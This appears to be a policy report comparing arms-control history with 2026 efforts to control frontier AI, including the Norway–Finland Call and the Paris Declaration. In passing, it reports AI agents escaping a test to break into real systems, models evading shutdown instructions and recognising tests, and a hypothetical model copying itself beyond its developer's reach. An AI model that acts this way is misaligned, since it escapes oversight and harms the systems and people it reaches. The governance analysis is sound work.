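In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so a single objector can block an agreement. According to the Charity & Security Network, like-minded states and non-governmental organisations negotiated outside it, with campaigners taking a direct part. Austria wrote the early drafts and Norway hosted the final talks. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.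 Lemieux (2018) chose this case for a study of how security norms spread partly because the process was so simple, so its lessons may not apply to harder cases.

The organisers of the landmine treaty could move quickly because they were willing to go ahead without the objectors. Norway used the same method for a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. The mine-clearance charity MAG says the landmine treaty inspired the one on cluster munitions.

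The nuclear ban treaty began with conferences that Norway, Mexico and Austria held on what nuclear explosions do to people. A majority in the UN General Assembly then opened negotiations, and 122 states adopted a text in July 2017 without any nuclear-armed state taking part. Norway, a NATO member, hosted the first conference but did not join the treaty.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that rejected nuclear deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons but put off creating a trust fund for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The declaration required little of the members because they had no nuclear weapons to give up, but the fund would have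 been expensive.

Supporters of these bans say that a norm can change behaviour even where governments have not signed. The best evidence may be Textron's announcement in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions. Textron was then the last American manufacturer of the weapons, and the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. The company cited falling orders and the political climate.

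Such effects have proved fragile. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of cluster munition procurement and increased spending by nuclear-armed states on their arsenals. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, and Ukraine says it has suspended its membership for the duration of the war, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five countries that left border Russia, which never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. The total might have been much higher without the treaty, so the figure does not show that the ban failed. But the departures suggest that countries may abandon a norm when they come to fear a neighbour that never accepted it.

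### When great powers went first

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on a new UN atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, then the only ones in existence, after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first, and refused to surrender its own veto. At the end of the year ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

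Historians still argue about whether either government really wanted a deal, but the order of the steps would have troubled even a well-meaning rival. While the authority took shape, the United States would have kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make them, while Moscow would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme. Ronan records a British delegate saying in 1961 that the plan, if accepted, might have solved the problem of nuclear spread. That was true, but the plan required the most from the Soviet Union, which had the least reason to accept it. Beijing could see an American proposal to freeze frontier AI similarly, because a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power.

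The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached agreement on the Partial Test Ban Treaty by narrowing its scope. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, after fallout from an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three countries began talks four years later, but the talks stalled over inspections because instruments abroad could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. They settled the text in less than two weeks.

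France and China refused to sign, but Hunt notes that France moved its tests underground in 1974 and China did so in 1980. This is better evidence for the power of norms than the landmine treaty, though in this case the two states with the most nuclear weapons had already joined. The test ban treaty did much less to slow the arms race, and most of the nuclear tests ever conducted came after it.

The superpowers could propose and draft limits on their own arsenals without anyone else. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes their agreements as narrow in scope but strong on verification, which let two hostile governments rely on them. China usually stayed out, and its forces were small enough not to matter. According to the brief, China's growing arsenal now makes even agreements between Washington and Moscow harder. Great-power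 agreements also bind the main holders only for as long as those states want them to. The last one between Washington and Moscow expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two without binding limits on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026).

### How well the pattern holds

In most of these cases a smaller state proposed limits, and the great powers decided whether the main holders of the weapons would accept them. The great powers' role is to be expected, since a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. A more useful question is whether a small state can make consent more likely, and the 1961 session of the General Assembly offers a rare comparison.

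On the same day that it adopted Ireland's resolution by acclamation, the Assembly adopted a Swedish one by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. The Swedish resolution ordered an inquiry into the conditions under which countries might promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or host anyone else's. Ronan reports that the United States, Britain, France and several of their allies had voted against it in committee. Hosting American weapons was part of NATO's defence. Both sponsors were neutral European countries, so the resolutions were probably received differently because of what they asked for. Ireland asked the nuclear powers not to give their weapons away, which they had little wish to do anyway. Sweden's text threatened an arrangement some of them relied on, and it led to no treaty.

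Latin America's ban on nuclear weapons fits the same explanation. Mexico and its neighbours drafted the treaty, and Hunt counts fifty meetings of their preparatory commission between 1965 and 1967. The nuclear powers later agreed to respect the ban, which did not cover any weapons they much wanted to keep in the region.

Sweden's resolution also shows how easily people forget the small-state proposals that failed. Poland's Rapacki Plan, which would have kept nuclear weapons out of central Europe, failed, as did Aiken's own earlier suggestion that foreign troops withdraw from the region. A list of treaties includes only the proposals that worked, which makes the proposers look more effective than they were. Great-power failures such as Baruch's, however, are still famous. We therefore cannot calculate a success rate for either group from these cases, and a government that launches an initiative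 on AI, as Finland and Norway did this year, should not assume that Canada's experience in 1997 is typical.

How much the main holders of a weapon would have to give up seems to predict the outcome of an arms control proposal better than the proposer's size does. This is a problem for AI, because an agreement that covered most of the present hazard would have to limit the United States and China. The two countries might readily accept a non-proliferation agreement under which they kept their frontier systems and stopped other countries from building them.

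### Where AI differs from weapons

In the nuclear cases, governments owned the weapons and directed the people who built them. With frontier AI, a government that signed an agreement would have to impose it on private companies, which could lobby against the law or challenge it in court. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent because it opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. Both a smaller state and the major powers played a part in it. Australia circulated a model text that helped finish the drafting, and the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, both joined. Private ownership may sometimes help, since a company can respond to public pressure that its government ignores, as Textron did.

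AI also has far more civilian uses than landmines do. In 1967 India's delegate in Geneva said that his government could tolerate inequality in nuclear weapons but not an "atomic apartheid" in economic development, according to Hunt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology was meant to address this complaint. The same bargain would be harder to make for AI because the same model can write hospital software and attack a power grid, so there may be no separate peaceful version to share.

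The pace of AI development is another difficulty. Fourteen months was very fast for a treaty, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. A landmine made in 1997 is still recognisably what the treaty bans, whereas a treaty that named a particular AI capability or a fixed amount of computing could be out of date before it entered into force. Negotiators could let a standing body revise the technical limits, but states would then have to accept rules they had not yet seen, and the great powers would probably demand a veto over changes, as they did in 1967.

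Uncertainty about the future could also make a fair agreement easier to reach. Young borrowed the idea of a "veil of uncertainty", under which negotiators cannot predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. A government that does not know whether it will be ahead or behind in five years has a reason to want rules it could accept in either position. This would help only if Washington and Beijing were unsure who would win, but each may be confident of its own chances.

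AI models are also harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialised plants to make, but anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can easily copy them. Deleting a model is also less final than destroying a stockpile of mines, because another copy may exist elsewhere. Methods borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation are therefore much better suited to controlling the training of frontier models, which requires large numbers of scarce chips, than to controlling models that have already spread.

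Sweden's seismologists could detect nuclear tests from abroad because the explosions shook the ground in other countries. Outside observers have no comparable way to tell what a data centre is running. If the great powers followed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and banned only what each could detect from abroad, they would leave out most of what matters. Sweden's timing is easier to copy. Its experts started work on verification twenty years before governments had a comprehensive test ban to sign, and a middle power could begin similar work on AI without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. It would still need access to advanced chips and a working data centre to test its methods.

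## Who has moved first on control of frontier AI

Britain was the first government to bring states together over the risks of frontier AI. When its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced a summit at the United Nations in September 2023, he named a possible loss of control among the dangers, according to Global Issues' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023). At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on managing the risks together, as Dawn reported. The United States and China both signed. The summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release, according to Quartz. At Seoul in 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments, and governments agreed to cooperate through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The institutes' network continues as the International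 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which no longer has "safety" in its name. The broad agreement between governments did not last beyond the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, attended, as Regjeringen.no's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* records, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

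### Appeals from the people who build AI

The first pushes for control of frontier AI in 2026 came from outside governments. In July, a conference of Nobel laureates, AI researchers and nuclear experts at the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The more than 200 participants included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The participants asked for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command, and for measures to stop AI systems from improving themselves automatically unless people could monitor and halt them.

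On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that automation. Clarke calls the request vague, but asking for tools first makes some sense. A laboratory that slows down on a rival's word needs a way to check that the rival has slowed too, and nobody has a reliable one.

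In September, the heads of AI companies themselves proposed a slowdown. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 14 September 2026) refers to new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that Altman gave Amodei his full support.

The executives wanted their rivals to slow down too, as the theory of public goods would predict. But a company gives up nothing by making an appeal if no government responds, so the companies' next actions will be better evidence of their sincerity.

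### The call from Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to these warnings by telling the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, reported that he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political answer. Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released the one-page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In Young's terms, developers and scientists had supplied intellectual leadership, and Norway and Finland supplied entrepreneurial leadership.

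The leaders who signed made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
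3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The third request is the most ambitious but has the weakest verb. States that "explore" an institution have done what the leaders asked even if they decide against it. The first request is also odd, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself and its competitors. Only a legislature can, and the leaders who signed did not commit to proposing such a law at home. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", but their requests bind nobody, including the leaders themselves.

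Testing before release would also miss part of the problem that prompted the Call. The leaders cite AI systems that bypassed testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model and happened during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of the leaders were from Finland, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) listed 21 countries and the Commission. Aguirre and others have given a figure of 22 countries, which may include later endorsements, since the text stayed open to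 them, or may come from counting leaders as countries.

Eleven of the original 20 countries belong to NATO, including Germany, Canada, Spain and Turkey. The other nine include Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. This is a wider spread than a European initiative might have drawn, although none of the 20 is in Latin America. A few signatories control something that AI developers need, most clearly the Netherlands with its chip-making machines, but the leaders did not mention using any such advantage.

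Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. An interviewer in Oslo asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He partly conceded the point, replying that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had when frontier research was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries.

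By October, Norway's government was preparing a strategy for AI safety, according to Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*. On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI testing bodies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, and the work depends on "available resources". The statement is also about using AI, since the two ministers agreed to look for AI-enabled military systems that their countries could develop together.

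### At the United Nations

Støre and Stubb had timed the Call for the week when world leaders gather in New York. On the day they released it, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. A UN timeline shows that the panel had already warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres had called for coordinated international action the week before. In his farewell address on 22 September, he asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump, addressing the same gathering, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

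The Security Council took up the subject the next day. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Bengio was scheduled to speak first, followed by Altman, with Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue joining remotely. BNN Bloomberg reports that Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and that Altman argued that rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before. The executives asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

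Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, notes that the CEOs' request for rules put them directly at odds with Trump. American reluctance is usually explained by the harm rules would do to American companies, but the request complicates that explanation because it came from two of the companies with most to lose. They may have expected common standards to weigh more heavily on smaller competitors, but even then Washington could not easily claim to be refusing on their behalf. The briefing did not oblige any state to act, and the United States or China could veto any binding order that followed.

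China's published position is closer to the Call than the American one is, and it already includes much of what Støre and Stubb asked for. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control. It favoured testing systems according to their risk and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered Shanghai as its seat.

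China's 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. This is a complaint about American limits on chip exports, and it suggests that China would want access to technology in return for accepting oversight. China's leaders may also prefer an organisation they host to one that grows out of a list that includes eleven NATO members. These motives are guesses, because China's statements do not explain why it stayed out. The statements also leave open whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre. Supporting an institution would require no real concession from China until it had to admit them.

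Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither the United States nor China has joined the 2026 declarations on frontier models.

### The Paris Declaration

France had not signed the Call in September. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own meeting at the Élysée Palace, which around 50 people joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed.

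The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine of each. The nine states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text omits it. This difference matters little for now because no signatory took on a specific duty to verify anything.

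Five of the nine states were on the Call's original list. The nine also include France, Britain and Japan, which were not on that list and have more AI capacity than most of the countries on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States and China stayed out again, as did Google and Meta. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions but did not sign.

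The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and dangers from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The Bletchley signatories had already referred to problems of control, but in Paris governments and developers agreed to test for them jointly.

Several of the other commitments are fairly definite. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and in a new public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The Hugging Face incident began at that stage, which the Call's demand for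 testing before release would not have covered.

Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which lets a company change little. All the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of that promise depends on the standards, and few countries have any that require developers to evaluate their models.

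Other passages contain no promise. Governments only "recognize" the need for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models but do not say what they will do about it. On incident reporting, the signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but on the details they only recognize the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

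The shutdown clause only requires developers to be able to stop operations "within their control", which leaves out the cases where AI is hardest to control. If an AI system copied itself to outside machines, or if thousands of users had downloaded its parameters, the developer could keep its promise in full and the system would still be running. The companies also did not agree to demonstrate that their shutdown mechanisms work. This matters because models in laboratory tests have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being switched off.

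An alert system could help sooner, at modest cost. Hugging Face and OpenAI have signed the declaration. A shared channel with agreed categories of incident might have cut the five days of public uncertainty about the intruder in July to hours, although it could not have helped before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. The companies have agreed to measure dangers and to have an off switch, but they have not agreed on which results would oblige them to use it.

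### Who proposed what, and who would pay

| Initiative | Proposer | Signatories | Main absentees | Duties | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Cooperate in understanding and managing risks | None in the text |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI developers | More than 1,300 developers and company leaders | Governments | None for governments; a request that Washington support tools for pacing | No sum reported |
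| Slowdown proposal, September 2026 | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Company leaders | Governments | A slower pace, with no legal force | No sum reported |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Three requests, none binding | None |
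| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | France | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels; an alert mechanism only to be explored | None |
| UK-Norway statement, November 2026 | Britain and Norway | The same two | Open only to the two | Explore cooperation on testing | "Available resources" |

Nobody has offered any money. That may not matter yet for most of these duties, since a company can pay for its own shutdown mechanism. It matters more for the Call's second request, trusted evaluation in every region, because someone must pay for staff and computing power in countries that have little of either. The leaders did not say who. Similarly, members of the nuclear ban treaty all supported the principle of helping victims but put off their fund for it when they had to pay.

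### Declarations without Washington and Beijing

The obvious objection to both texts is that neither binds the government of a leading developer. Neither Norway nor all the signatories of the Call acting together can order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop a training run. Britain comes closest to being an exception because Google DeepMind is based there, but the laboratory's American parent company did not sign in Paris.

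Supporters can reply that declarations create standards that later texts adopt and reluctant states come to accept. There is some early evidence for this. The Paris signatories cited the Call, and they included France, Britain and Japan, which had stayed out of the Call seven weeks earlier. But the Paris text weakened some of the Call's demands. It replaced "mandatory" testing with evaluation where appropriate, and it dropped the international institution and the capability thresholds, leaving only a possible cooperation mechanism for incidents. Ireland made a similar trade in 1961, when it moved inspection into a preamble to win Soviet support. The Paris text is stronger than the Call on shutdown and whistleblowers, but these additions apply mainly to companies, while the provisions it dropped would have constrained states.

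A second reply is that the companies signed for themselves. This reply is stronger than it would have been in most earlier arms control, because these firms own the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic build two of the strongest families of models, and they can keep their word without their government's participation. But Google, which builds a third, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. A signatory that accepted real delay would lose ground to them. The companies will probably keep the easy promises, such as installing a shutdown mechanism. The declaration will be tested when keeping a promise would require one of them to give up a product launch.

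Governments could make the companies' promises harder to abandon. The companies have agreed to comply with standards that national authorities set, so a signatory state could write a demanding standard, hold them to that commitment, and put the standard into law. Aguirre urges every country to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, which a state can do even if it hosts no frontier developer. Companies would take the threat seriously if countries with large markets made it together. It would work much less well against the riskiest activity, since a company can train and test a dangerous model internally without selling it abroad.

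The objection therefore holds for restraint, because only the United States and China can impose it on most of the industry. It is weaker for common tests and incident reports, which are useful even when some developers do not take part, and which a later agreement between the great powers would need.

Getting that later agreement may take a worse crisis than the one in July. In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Hugging Face incident, a small crisis, helped produce two declarations and a Security Council briefing within four months, but no binding rule. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. Unlike the lists drawn up in September and November,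 the G20 includes both the United States and China.

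## What armed forces and defence ministries have agreed and prepared

The Call and the Paris Declaration came from presidents, prime ministers and companies. Defence ministries have discussed AI for longer in other meetings, but those have mostly been about whether a person or a machine decides to use force. They have agreed on much less that would help if an AI system escaped its developer's control, although some of what armed forces already have would be useful in that case.

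### What a defence establishment can contribute

A defence ministry influences AI companies most directly by buying their products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 eight companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon could make safe behaviour a condition of such deals, and a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would partly do this. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.

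The Hugging Face incident shows that such a law might have gaps. OpenAI is a Pentagon supplier, so it would probably have had to report what its agents did. But the seven days would start only when the company discovered that the problem was material, and OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on warning signs for weeks. The report would also have gone to the Pentagon, and Vincent doesn't mention any requirement for the Pentagon to warn the victim.

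Purchasing power can also work against safeguards. Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of its Claude models for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. The two fell out early in 2026, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements. Other suppliers may have concluded that they would lose business if they imposed restrictions.

Armed forces have long tested what they buy. They fire a missile many times on a range before they rely on it, for example, and assume it will behave the same way in war. That assumption is weaker for frontier models, which increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A ministry would therefore need reports on how a model behaves in daily use as well as its test results. The Senate bill would provide some of these reports, but it is still a proposal.

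Military intelligence services could watch for dangerous AI projects abroad much as they watch for weapons programmes. They can trace chips and find large data centres, and they may recruit someone who knows what a laboratory is training, which satellites cannot show. But they collect this information mainly to learn how far ahead a rival is. A government that warned others about a reckless foreign laboratory might expose its source, and the main declarations on military AI do not require such warnings.

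Many armed forces also have cyber units that can trace an intruder and restore a damaged network, and these skills would also help against AI agents. It is harder to find out quickly whose agents they are. The alert mechanism in the Paris Declaration is only an idea to be explored, so a military unit that faced an incident like July's might know no more about the intruder than Hugging Face did.

A hotline could reduce that uncertainty between governments. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. An official could use either link to explain that an attack came from an AI that had escaped during a test, although neither was built for AI incidents. The other side would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call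 from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A useful procedure for AI incidents would have to settle in advance what evidence each side would send.

Civilian agencies now do most of the enforcing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Armed forces could do far more, up to sabotaging a rival's project, but no international agreement on AI gives them that job.

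### Declarations and votes on military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. The declaration is not binding. Its endorsers accept that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must stay within a responsible human chain of command. They also accept that armed forces should be able to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves. This last provision is close to the shutdown promise that AI companies made in Paris three years later, and it is the clearest treatment of the control problem in any of the main military texts. But it covers only systems that armed forces have deployed, so it would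 not have applied to OpenAI's test.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024, according to a February commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The Spanish government's list of endorsements, in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45. Neither the United States nor China is on it, though at least one of them endorsed each earlier document, according to RSIS.

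Eight NATO members are also missing from the Spanish list: the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty too, and Russia may be the reason they want to keep their military options unrestricted. But Finland also left the treaty and still endorsed the A Coruña text, which weakens this explanation.

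The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty at the summit as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves while adversaries go ahead. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin thinks that Washington wanted to avoid transparency and keep room for covert operations. He thinks Beijing found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead. Jin is harder on the American motives than on the Chinese ones, but the Chinese complaint matches Beijing's published objections to exclusive groups, and a country that is behind in a technology has good reason to distrust rules that the leading countries wrote.

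The UN General Assembly voted on three related resolutions on 1 December 2025. The table lists the results alongside the other agreements, using figures from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Text | Sponsor or host | Support | Main states opposed or outside | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | 47 states by November 2023 | China, Russia | Responsible military use, including the ability to deactivate faulty systems |
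| REAIM, 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | More than 50 states | Russia | Responsible military use |
| REAIM, 2024 | South Korea, with the Netherlands | More than 60 states | China, Russia | Responsible military use |
| REAIM, February 2026 | Spain | 45 states | United States, China, Russia | 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Netherlands and South Korea | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Three days of informal talks in Geneva |
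| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Austria | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea; China abstained | Work towards an instrument on such weapons |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | The Assembly's disarmament committee | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea | Human control of nuclear command systems |
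| Weapons convention review, November 2026 | 128 member states | Consensus | None formally | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons |

In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having voted for the previous year's. Its delegation said that the text started down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution only arranged a meeting, so the objection was to what the meeting might lead to. The United States also changed its vote from yes to no on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the SIPRI Yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), attributes that change partly to the new administration. The United States was now voting with Russia, two years after launching its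 own declaration on responsible military AI. When a great power leads by declaration, an election can end that leadership. Smaller sponsors have been more consistent, and Austria has brought a resolution on autonomous weapons three years in a row.

The Geneva talks of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Many governments may not yet have much to say on the subject. When the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, 31 states replied, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI.

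### Autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. These are commonly understood as weapons that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. An expert group has led the talks since 2017. It has agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can hold a machine to account. Support has also grown for banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest.

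The experts have had more trouble agreeing on what the rules would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states feared that it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and attacking a target. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a longer list of steps would exclude more weapons from the rules. Bruun and colleagues think these disputes over wording are about which weapons states will be able to keep.

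Most states now accept the Dutch chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in place of a demand for "meaningful human control", which some states had read as requiring constant human attention. Under the newer phrase, an officer might supervise a ship's missile defence loosely at sea and much more closely near a port. Austria and Pakistan argue that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States treats it as useful guidance. If Austria is right, an army that fields a weapon without such control is already breaking the law. On the American view, states would need a new treaty to forbid it, and the United States opposes binding rules.

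In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister welcomed an agreement among 128 states. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states backed a new General Assembly resolution in October, almost the same number as the year before. The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next.

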